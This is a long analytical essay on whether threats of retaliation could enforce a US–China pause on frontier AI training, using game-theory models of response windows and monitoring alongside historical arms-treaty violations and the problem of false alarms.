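Both states keep adding chips during the pause. Their total compute doubles every six months, but because research has diminishing returns, their capacity for research doubles only once a year. A follower that breaks out in the second year starts from the same level of AI as one that breaks out on the first day, but it has much more compute and so catches up faster.

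| Month of the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so the agreement is still barely worth having at month 18. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the critical window of 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither state would consider that worthwhile.

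A government that judged its safety by how far its rival's best model trailed its own would see a steady six-month lead, even as the time it had to respond fell by half. It would therefore also need to watch how many chips the rival was installing. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

Time spent preparing a response also shortens the window. A government might need weeks to confirm a finding and decide what to do, and more time to move chips back to development. If restarting development takes one month, the last date on which the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it takes two months, that date moves to month 10.9.

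These dates are early compared with what some advocates of a pause want. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, the United States and China would pause for five years. In the example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and additional matched safety research extends it to month 25.5.

### Near equals have less time

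In the main example, the follower's own research would progress at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of AI. Gan also considers followers that start six months behind but rely entirely on their own research. The table compares them with the main example and adds a case, calculated with his formula, in which the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute.

| Follower | Time to catch up at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
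|---|---|---|
| Main example, mostly copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| A quarter of the leader's compute, no copying | 8.0 | About 3 |
| Half the leader's compute, no copying | 6.0 | Never starts |
| The same compute, no copying | 4.4 | Never starts |

A follower with as much compute as the leader can cover the six-month gap in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either state would accept. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could start, but by the same formula it would last only about five months.

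If both states have the same capabilities, either can take the lead as soon as it cheats. Inspectors can then deter cheating only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a state needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it can never start if the state needs only six.

It's hard to say which case best describes the United States and China. Their models are probably only months apart, but Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centers, which makes China look more like a follower with less compute. China would have less to gain from a breakout if it were further behind, but it might also expect less from the agreement. In the model, if the leader would get 60% of control in a race instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less by cooperating and is more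 tempted to break out.

American chip controls keep China's compute down, which gives the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout. But they can also make China expect a smaller share of whatever the two countries would otherwise compete for, which gives it less reason to keep an agreement.

### When the wronged state would rather wait

The analysis so far has assumed that the wronged state always responds to a timely finding, but it may not want to. By the time inspectors report a violation, the threat has already failed to deter it, and the government must choose between joining a race (payoff R) and continuing to wait (payoff S). The threat is credible only if R is higher than S.

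In Gan's model, that requires

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y.

The left side is what the wronged state gains by racing. Z is the value of controlling advanced AI, χ is the share of control the state expects to get, and p₂ is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe. The right side is what it loses by racing. The term c − d is the extra cost of development, and Y is the value of surviving. Racing puts the state's survival at greater risk because p₂ is higher than p₁, the risk of catastrophe when only the cheat develops AI.

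With the baseline payoffs, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so racing is the better choice, but only by 0.4.

As in the earlier models, fear of a race gives a cheat more to lose but gives the other side less reason to respond. The next table varies the risk of catastrophe in a race and keeps Gan's other inputs fixed.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Would the wronged state race? | Chance of timely detection needed | Critical window (months) |
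|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 44% | 17.3 |
| 30% | Yes | 37% | 10.3 |
| 40% (baseline) | Yes | 32% | 6.9 |
| 50% | Yes, barely | 28% | 4.9 |
| 60% | No | No rate is enough | None |

With these inputs, an agreement that depends on this threat can start only if governments put the risk of a race between about 27% and 53%. At 20%, the states don't fear a race enough to pay for the monitoring that would prevent one. At 60%, the threat isn't credible, because the wronged state would rather let the cheater win than join the race.

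The baseline risk of 40% is well within that range, but in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the paper, a full-speed race between the two states ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The wronged state's gain from racing then falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost of 0.6. It would rather keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less dangerous. After 6.1 months, the wronged state would be willing to race, so its threat becomes credible. By month 10.4, the response window is too short for the threat to work at the baseline cost of monitoring. The threat can therefore support the agreement for only about four months, and something else would have to hold the agreement together for the first half year.

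A milder scenario, in which a race carries a 28% risk, is no better. The threat is credible from the first day, but the agreement is worth so little that it can hold only until month 0.1, or about three days.

Fear of catastrophe can also restrain a state that is considering cheating. With Gan's baseline payoffs, a state that saw more than a 34% risk of catastrophe from its own breakout would get less from cheating successfully than from complying, so it wouldn't need deterring. The threat is therefore most likely to fail when the two sides disagree about the danger. If one government thinks its own scientists can control a powerful model, and the other thinks a race would probably be fatal, the first has a reason to cheat and little reason to expect retaliation.

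### How sure must the cheat be of a response?

A cheat will rarely know whether its rival would carry out the threat. Suppose q is the chance that inspectors catch the cheat in time, and r is the chance it gives to its rival responding if they do. In Gan's example, deterrence requires q × r to be at least 32%. If the cheat puts r at 50%, q has to be at least 64%. If it puts r below 32%, even certain detection won't deter it.

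The threat must be more believable because the states will accept only limited monitoring. At the start of the pause, the most they would accept gives inspectors a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. To be deterred, a potential cheat must then believe that a response is at least 65% likely.

Each of Iklé's reasons for doing little would lower that estimate. A trade truce, a divided public or an approaching election could persuade a cheat that the other side wouldn't respond. A government might still respond against its interests, because its leaders are angry or its military fears the cheat more than it fears a catastrophe. A cautious cheat would have to allow for this, so a doubtful threat may still deter to some extent. But in this example, a state that expects its rival to do nothing most of the time will cheat however good the inspectors are.

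### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and Gan chose most of its inputs himself. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control of advanced AI, and he calls the other national values illustrative too. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the high risk of catastrophe come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Month 18.9 follows from these inputs and is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

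Some of the model's assumptions favor the agreement. Inspectors never accuse an innocent state, and a timely response fully restores the wronged state's position in the race. The leader also always has 12 months to break out, however much its compute grows. If its window shrank as well and a breakout required 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement would end at month 12.4.

Other assumptions make an agreement look harder than it may be. The two states decide once for each review of the agreement, so they can't restrain each other with the prospect of future cooperation, as they could in the repeated game. Gan also treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. But in his own simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be first to reach AI better than human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary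 lead would have to be useful in itself, perhaps for a military or cyber operation, to justify the value he gives to a successful breakout.

The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. The window shrinks because a state with more compute can do the same research faster, and it shrank in every variation Gan tried in which the states had any time to respond at the start. The result depends on both states continuing to add compute during the pause. If the agreement also limited the number of chips, the window would shrink more slowly or stop shrinking.

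### Retaliation also hurts the retaliator and everyone else

A government loses little by imposing a fine, but a state that responds to a violation by racing puts its own population at risk. In Gan's baseline, the risk of catastrophe rises from 20% when only the cheating state is developing AI to 40% when both states are. The wronged state accepts the higher risk because it regains a half share of control over the technology.

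Other countries face the same added risk without getting a share of control. Suppose a third country cares only about surviving and, like the two powers, values survival at 1. Its expected payoff is 0.9 if both powers comply, 0.8 if one breaks out and the other waits, and 0.6 if they race. It would want the threat to exist, since the threat may prevent a breakout. But after a breakout, it would want the wronged state not to carry out the threat.

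Gan's model has only two states, so it leaves out the pressure that other governments might put on the wronged state not to retaliate. Its allies could urge it to hold back, and a state that cheats could count on that. Defecting in turn could lead to a catastrophe for which governments can't compensate other countries. Tariffs also hurt bystanders, as European and American food producers found during the Airbus dispute, but governments can lift them. A country that signed the agreement to reduce its own danger might see little difference between the state that broke it first and the state that defected in response.

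A smaller response would be less dangerous, but it is hard to make one work, because the wronged state has to develop AI fast enough to restore its position, and that speed increases the risk. This differs from many responses to an arms violation, such as building missiles after another country deploys its own illegally. The responding country may never use those missiles, whereas a retaliatory training run creates much of the danger in itself.

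### Retaliation can't undo a trained model

Unlike a state with too many missiles, a state that has trained a forbidden model can't prove that it has deleted the model, even if it wants to return to compliance. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies, because developers run the same model on many machines at once and save versions as training goes on. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone could extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Inspectors could start watching the developer after the discovery, but someone might already have moved a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and classes the development of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

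The cheat can also keep benefiting from the model without training another. If the model can automate AI research, its owner can use it to find better methods, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Restoring the old limit on training compute would then not stop the cheat's advantage from growing. To stop that, both states would have to monitor how chips are used to run models as well as to train them, which Barnett expects to be much harder.

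In Gan's model, the response window closes when the cheat catches up with its rival. But the chance to return to the old agreement may disappear earlier, when the cheat finishes training its first dangerous model. In the first section's example, the training run took 30 days, and Shavit's inspectors had up to another 30 days after it ended to find it. The inspectors could meet that deadline and leave the wronged state plenty of time to race, but it would be too late to stop the model from being trained.

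As in the repeated game, the threat is also weaker if the cheat keeps its model after being caught. Gan assumes that a timely response returns both states to an equal race. If the cheat's head start instead gives it 60% of control, its payoff after getting caught rises from 1.0 to 1.24, and inspectors need a 36% chance of catching it in time instead of 32%. The critical window grows to about eight months, so the agreement ends between months 14 and 15 instead of at month 18.9.

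If the head start gives the cheat more than two-thirds of control, the wronged state would do better to wait than to take on the costs and dangers of a race for less than a third. The cheat may therefore not expect a late response. A government's threat to race might be credible if it discovers the violation in the first month but not if it discovers it in the sixth.

### Would alarmed leaders follow through?

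One reason for more confidence is that Barnett expects leaders alarmed enough to restrain their own AI to also enforce the limits against others. If he is right, the governments that sign a serious agreement would mostly be the ones willing to defend it. He also considers a lack of deterrence reversible, since leaders unwilling to enforce an agreement can change their minds.

This answers some of Iklé's concerns well. A government that thinks a forbidden model could kill its citizens is unlikely to forget the violation after a few months or to care more about a trade deal. It might also be willing to spend much more on its response.

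But Barnett is writing about deterrence in general, and the only form of enforcement he specifies is military force to disrupt a rival's AI development. Fear of AI is a much stronger reason to stop a dangerous project in another country than to start a second one at home. The leaders most committed to the agreement could be the least willing to race, so their alarm would make a threat of sabotage more believable and a threat to defect in turn less believable.

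Alarmed leaders might still race if they feared a rival's control of advanced AI more than they feared the technology itself. In the credibility condition, this means Z is large compared with Y. With Gan's other baseline inputs, a state that valued control at 10 instead of 4 would join a race with a 70% risk of catastrophe. Its threat would be easy to believe, but it would also be strongly tempted to cheat, because a successful breakout would be worth 8.0 to it and compliance 5.2.

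## What happened when parties to arms treaties were caught cheating?

No state has yet had an AI agreement to break, so the models in the last two sections use invented payoffs. The closest real evidence comes from arms treaties that bound both the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia. The two sides had roughly equal nuclear forces, and neither could make the other comply. In the four cases below, Washington accused Moscow of a serious violation, and its responses ranged from a private protest to leaving the treaty. Moscow clearly undid the violation in only one case.

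### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against missiles. It also restricted large radars, because a nationwide defense needs them and they take years to build. A country that saw one going up in the wrong place would have years of warning. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memorandum by Nitze and Timbie, quotes the rule that each country had to place new radars for early warning of a missile attack "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward".

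Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border. It faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Soviets seem to have chosen the site to save money, since a legal site in the far north would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. Two former Soviet arms control experts, whose account Michael Krepon retells in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), wrote that the defense minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site. If asked, Soviet officials were to say that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

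An American satellite spotted the Soviet radar in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Washington complained through the treaty's consultative commission, and Moscow replied that the radar was for space tracking. But in an internal note of December 1986, translated by the National Security Archive, Soviet officials admitted that it contradicted the treaty. The CIA had privately worked out that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, according to Hoffman (2010) in *The Glasnost tours*. Twenty US senators were still describing it in 1988 as a probable command center for missile defense.

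In October 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to halt construction of the radar for a year, and Secretary of State George Shultz replied that only dismantling it would be acceptable. Soviet ministers then considered offering, as "a measure of last resort", to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, according to a memo at the National Security Archive. Moscow made a similar offer publicly in July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. President Reagan wanted to develop missile defenses in space, and his administration did not accept the offer.

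The United States could have defected in turn by suspending part of the ABM Treaty. That July, Reagan's national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent him *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, which included a staff paper on whether to declare the Soviet radar a material breach. That declaration would have legally allowed a suspension. Most officials thought the radar qualified, but they disagreed about whether to say so, and no agency had proposed suspending anything. Opponents feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak in Moscow, and that a declaration might provoke Congress into passing laws to keep the country in the treaty. Supporters argued that if this administration couldn't call Krasnoyarsk a material breach, later ones would have little hope of doing so for less obvious violations.

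The United States responded to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, by withholding new agreements. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review*, issued on August 31, 1988, made dismantling the radar a condition of any new treaty on long-range nuclear arms (START) or on defenses in space. It also reserved the right to a proportionate response later. Reagan left office the following January without declaring a material breach. He wrote in his diary, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that there was no time.

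In September 1989, Gorbachev gave way and wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On October 23, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". Demolition had begun by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991. Gorbachev's promise came more than six years after the satellite discovered the radar, but the delay did little military harm because the Soviet Union had never finished building it.

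Shevardnadze said the decision was meant to save the ABM Treaty and to open the way to START. His wish to open the way to START suggests that withholding new agreements worked. His wish to save the ABM Treaty suggests that an unspoken threat to defect in turn also worked, since Moscow had kept asking the United States to promise to stay in the treaty. Gorbachev's general change of course may explain the decision as much as either. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year* reports that at the meeting where Shevardnadze announced the dismantling, he also dropped the demand that a deal on space weapons come before START.

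Reagan did respond in kind over different limits, those in SALT II, an earlier agreement on long-range weapons. The US Senate never ratified it, but the two countries had been informally observing it. In May 1986 Reagan announced that Soviet violations had undermined SALT II and that the United States would no longer base its forces on the agreement's limits, as the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records. American forces exceeded one of the limits that November, but the Soviet Union kept the new missile that Washington had complained about.

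### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came out of a threat to respond in kind. In 1979 NATO decided to answer new Soviet missiles by putting American ones in Europe, while offering to negotiate limits on both. The treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km but allowed those launched from ships and aircraft. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

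That exception made cheating easier. A country could test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile elsewhere. In 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, explained in *Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Violation* how Russia had used the exception to disguise its 9M729 cruise missile. Russia tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

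American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation. After the United States revealed the name of the missile in question in late 2017, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its longest flight had covered less than 480 km.

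For several years the response was mostly talk. The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016 without progress, and Russia apparently deployed the missile the next month. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against companies involved in making the missile and began research on an American land-based missile of the same range. The treaty allowed such research but banned testing or possessing the missile. The administration promised to stop both the economic measures and the research if Russia complied.

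This was a public threat to defect in turn. Congress approved $48 million for the research in fiscal 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*. The threat had no visible effect on Russia.

On October 20, 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. On December 4, the U.S. State Department (2018) declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. In January, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile that the United States said violated the treaty and demonstrate its range, if the United States would show that its missile-defense launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned cruise missiles. The United States rejected the offer and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Both countries suspended the treaty on February 2, 2019, and it ended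 on August 2, after the required six months' notice.

The United States had other reasons to leave the INF Treaty. A shorter Congressional Research Service report (2019) notes Trump's complaint that the treaty put his country at a disadvantage against China, which had never been bound by it. Krepon suspects that Russia's General Staff had resented the treaty from the start and wanted the missiles back, though he calls this speculation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* judges that neither government seriously tried to save the treaty after Trump announced that he would withdraw. If both had come to value mutual restraint (C) only slightly more than an open race (R), the threat to end the restraint could not deter Russia, and the United States lost little by carrying it out.

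America's allies were less keen to respond in kind. NATO defense ministers said in June 2019 that the alliance "will not mirror what Russia does" and ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. But once the treaty ended, the United States and Russia could both lawfully build the kind of missile that Russia had been building in secret. The United States tested a land-based cruise missile within three weeks, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that November.

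### New START

Bugos (2019) points out in *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* that the end of the INF Treaty left New START as the only agreement limiting U.S. and Russian nuclear forces. New START, in force since 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It required them to exchange data twice a year, notify each other when missiles moved, and accept up to 18 inspections a year.

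Russia's violation of New START could be detected without satellites or spies because it was a refusal to cooperate. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia formally halted them in August 2022. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing to reschedule inspections or attend the joint commission. According to Wasil and colleagues, this was the first such finding under the treaty. In February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, giving Western support for Ukraine as his main reason, but said Russia would respect the treaty's numerical limits.

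The United States responded within weeks by copying Russia's violation without going beyond it. In March 2023 it stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly data. On June 1 it stopped sending most notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, withheld telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test flight), and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The State Department called these steps countermeasures and said it would reverse them if Russia resumed compliance. The United States kept to the warhead limit and continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

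This response was quick, cautious and designed to meet the legal test for countermeasures, but Russia did not let inspections resume. Moscow wanted the United States to stop arming Ukraine and cared much less about American missile data, so losing the data gave it little reason to change course. The retaliation also left Washington no better informed. In January 2025 the State Department reported that it could not confirm Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024, and thought Russia might have gone slightly over it at times.

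New START expired on February 5, 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments never turned it into an agreement, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new one instead. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

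No new treaty limits have replaced the old ones. The restraint Lavrov promised is voluntary, and it depends on a threat to defect in turn, with very little verification. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads each missile carries.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

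The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons program at about the time it joined the convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. The first strong sign of a violation came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Reagan included biological weapons in a list of compliance concerns he sent to Congress in January 1984 (Reagan Library, 1984), but he had no means of inspecting the laboratories.

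The scale of the program became clear only when people who worked in it left. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested to Gorbachev's government. They kept the matter quiet, partly because their governments were negotiating over nuclear arms and German unification and did not want to weaken him. Western experts visited four sites in January 1991, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program and ordered an end to it. Russia then agreed to further visits, but these had lapsed by the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to visitors. The State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive program.

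The United States could have responded in kind by making biological weapons again, but few people in Washington wanted to. Nixon had given them up because they were unpredictable, they added little to a large nuclear arsenal, and keeping them encouraged poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass killing. Resuming production would have brought back all three problems without protecting anyone from Soviet anthrax. In the earlier notation, the American payoff was lower from an open race (R) than from complying alone (S), and Moscow could see that the threat to race was empty.

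Diplomacy at least produced an admission. As with the radar, Washington and London had influence because the Soviet government needed good relations with the West. They lost most of that influence as their relations with Russia worsened.

### Did retaliation bring anyone back into compliance?

In-kind retaliation did not restore compliance in any of the four cases.

| Case | Time from first evidence to main response | Main response | Did Moscow return to compliance? |
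|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 5 years | Refused new arms treaties | Yes, it dismantled the radar |
| 9M729 missile | About 11 years | Left the treaty | No |
| New START | About 7 months | Withheld the same information | No, the treaty expired |
| Biological weapons | About 11 years | Protested privately and asked for visits | It admitted the program but never proved that it had ended |

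The United States fully carried out a threat to defect in turn only over Russia's 9M729 missile, and that ended the INF Treaty. Its partial defection under New START left the warhead limit in place but didn't bring back inspections.

The Krasnoyarsk case turned out differently mainly because Gorbachev still wanted START and wanted the United States to stay in the ABM Treaty. By 2018 Russia had been under American sanctions over Ukraine for four years and had little left to lose in its relations with Washington. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and notes that reputation matters most when states expect to keep gaining from trade with each other. The Krasnoyarsk case fits that assumption, but in the two later cases reputation did little to restrain a government that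 had stopped expecting gains.

Washington's slowest responses would come too late under an AI agreement. Even its response to the New START violation, which was public from the start, took seven months, slightly longer than the critical window of 6.9 months in Gan's main example. The United States could respond slowly to Krasnoyarsk because the ABM Treaty restricted the part of a missile defense that took longest to build. An AI agreement can copy this by banning undeclared data centers as well as certain training runs. But the margin would be smaller, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, according to an estimate Finke cites.

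The radar violation was also easy to reverse. Nitze and Timbie proposed that the Soviet Union destroy two antennas and the buildings under them but keep the power supply, so that rebuilding would take as long as the negotiators had expected in 1972. Inspectors could watch a similar demolition at a data center and count the chips removed. But once a forbidden model existed, they couldn't restore the original lead time, because someone might have kept a copy.

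Four chosen cases can't prove much about whether the threat to defect in turn works. All of them begin with a violation, so they leave out every occasion when the threat deterred cheating. None involves China, and Moscow is the accused in all four, although it had complaints of its own, including one about American radars in Greenland and England. The outcomes also follow changes of leader in Moscow so closely that it is hard to isolate the effect of the American response.

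Retaliation would also look more effective with a different choice of cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States resumed within about two weeks. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. Both sides may have learned from the exchange that neither could gain by testing alone, though they probably learned more from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

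### Is AI more like missiles or germs?

The American threat to build intermediate-range missiles was believable because the Pentagon wanted them, whereas a threat to build anthrax bombs would not have been believable, because hardly anyone in Washington wanted those. The threat to defect in turn would therefore work better in an AI agreement if the wronged government wanted the forbidden models.

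Most governments today would want more capable AI models because they bring revenue and military advantages. American companies would be eager to resume large training runs as soon as their government allowed it. This demand makes AI look similar to missiles, and it makes the threat to race easy to believe.

The INF case shows the drawback of threatening to defect in turn. A government that wants the forbidden technology may treat a violation as a convenient reason to leave, and a rival that expects this has less reason to comply. If a president signed an AI limit reluctantly, under pressure from alarmed voters, a rival could easily believe the threat to race but would find it much harder to believe the promise to hold back in return for compliance.

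AI would look more like biological weapons to a government convinced that nobody could control the forbidden models, because that government would gain nothing by training one, whatever its rival did. But Nixon could give up biological weapons because American nuclear weapons already deterred biological attacks. A government that gave up advanced AI systems might have nothing comparable to protect it from a rival that kept building them, so its threat to build them too would be more believable than an American threat to make anthrax.

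The credibility of a threat to defect in turn also depends on where negotiators set the limit. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a size that companies have passed many times. A state that resumed such runs would know roughly what it was getting, and much of it would be profitable. A ban that applied only to superintelligence would be closer to the case of germ weapons, at least for governments that took the danger seriously. The threat is therefore likely to be more credible under a low limit than a high one, although the most important violations are those a high limit would forbid.

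As in Gan's model, the threat to defect in turn is weakest when the two governments disagree about the danger. Soviet commanders saw biological weapons as useful and American leaders did not, so the Soviet Union did not have to fear that the United States would retaliate by building its own.

Mistrust made the Soviet case worse. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were secretly running a program too. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. A government that has sincerely given up a kind of AI model can't credibly threaten to build it. But it can still let its rival's inspectors in, so that nobody on the other side cheats, wrongly believing they are only keeping up.

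## What happens when the evidence of cheating is doubtful or wrong?

Moscow had broken the treaty in all four of those cases, but inspectors can be wrong. They can miss a violation, so that an honest state goes on complying while its rival cheats, or raise a false alarm and accuse a state that has complied.

A false alarm is especially dangerous when the penalty is to defect in turn. Suppose the United States wrongly concludes that China has carried out a forbidden training run, and starts one of its own. Chinese leaders know they have kept the agreement, so they see the American run as the first violation and may think the accusation was an excuse. They then have as much reason to respond as if the United States had cheated on purpose. A court can order the European Commission to repay a mistaken fine, but it cannot undo a training run or a missile strike on a data center.

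### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose 5% of states cheat, and inspectors catch 90% of the cheats but also wrongly flag 5% of compliant states. In 2,000 reviews, inspectors would then flag 90 of the 100 cheats and 95 of the 1,900 compliant states. Only 90 of the 185 flagged states would be guilty, so a flagged state has about a 49% chance of being guilty.

The same inspections are much better at clearing a state. Of the 1,815 reviews that end without a flag, only ten, or about 0.6%, miss a cheat.

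The 49% depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only 1% of states cheat, a flagged state has about a 15% chance of being guilty. The better an agreement deters cheating, the larger the share of its alarms that will be false. Officials can also draw different conclusions from the same report. One who put the chance that a rival was cheating at 5% before the report would put it at 49% afterwards, while one who started at 50% would put it at 95%.

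Whether 49% is enough to act on depends on the payoffs. With Axelrod's numbers, a state that races instead of complying gains 1 per period if its rival is cheating (R instead of S) and loses 2 if its rival is honest (R instead of C). Racing is better only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cheating. With Gan's baseline payoffs, the gain is 0.4 and the loss is 1.5, so the threshold is 79%. A careful government would therefore not race in response to a single flag, but a rival that knew this would be less afraid of being flagged.

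Errors also add up over time. Suppose two states both comply, each quarterly review has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement. Five years contain 20 reviews, so the agreement survives with a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If each quarterly review had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and one false alarm ended the agreement, two states that never cheated would still lose their agreement within five years almost two times out of three. Monthly reviews with the same error rate would cut the chance of survival to about 5%, though they would also catch cheating sooner. For a 90% chance of surviving five years of quarterly reviews, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5% per review.

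False alarms weaken deterrence too, because complying no longer protects a state from punishment. Suppose inspectors wrongly flag a compliant state with probability a in each period, and every flag starts a permanent race. In the repeated game, the detection rate needed for deterrence then rises by

a × (T − R) / (C − R).

A 5% chance of a false alarm (a) raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 0.11 to 0.21 when the payoff from cheating (T) is 5, and from 0.5 to 0.78 when T is 12. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) leave false alarms out of their model but note that deals are harder to sustain when false alarms are more likely.

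### How one error keeps two states retaliating

Robert Jervis analyzed the wider problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm too, and all can end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Jervis thought the dilemma was most severe when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI could come close to this, since the same model might both defend computer networks and break into them. A government that retaliates after a false alarm by starting its own training run believes it is defending itself, and may not realize how threatening the run looks to a rival that has done nothing wrong.

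Under Tit for Tat, a single error can keep such a dispute going. Suppose both states follow this strategy, and inspectors wrongly report a Chinese violation in the first period.

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Complies, but inspectors report a violation |
| 2 | Defects in response to the report | Complies |
| 3 | Complies, copying China's last move | Defects, copying the American one |
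| 4 | Defects | Complies |

The two states keep taking turns retaliating. Each gets 5 in one period and 0 in the next, which averages 2.5 instead of the 3 that both would get by complying. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) describe the same cycle as lasting at least until the next mistake.

If inspectors raise a second false alarm during the cycle, both states defect in the same period and keep defecting because each copies the other. They can then start returning to compliance only if inspectors miss a violation, because one state must believe that the other has stopped defecting. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) attributes the cycle to Tit for Tat being too vengeful, since it answers every defection with another.

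A strategy called generous Tit for Tat repairs this by forgiving some defections at random. It always cooperates after the other side cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability g. The Swedish researcher Per Molander worked out the best level of generosity in 1985. In the notation used here, his formula is

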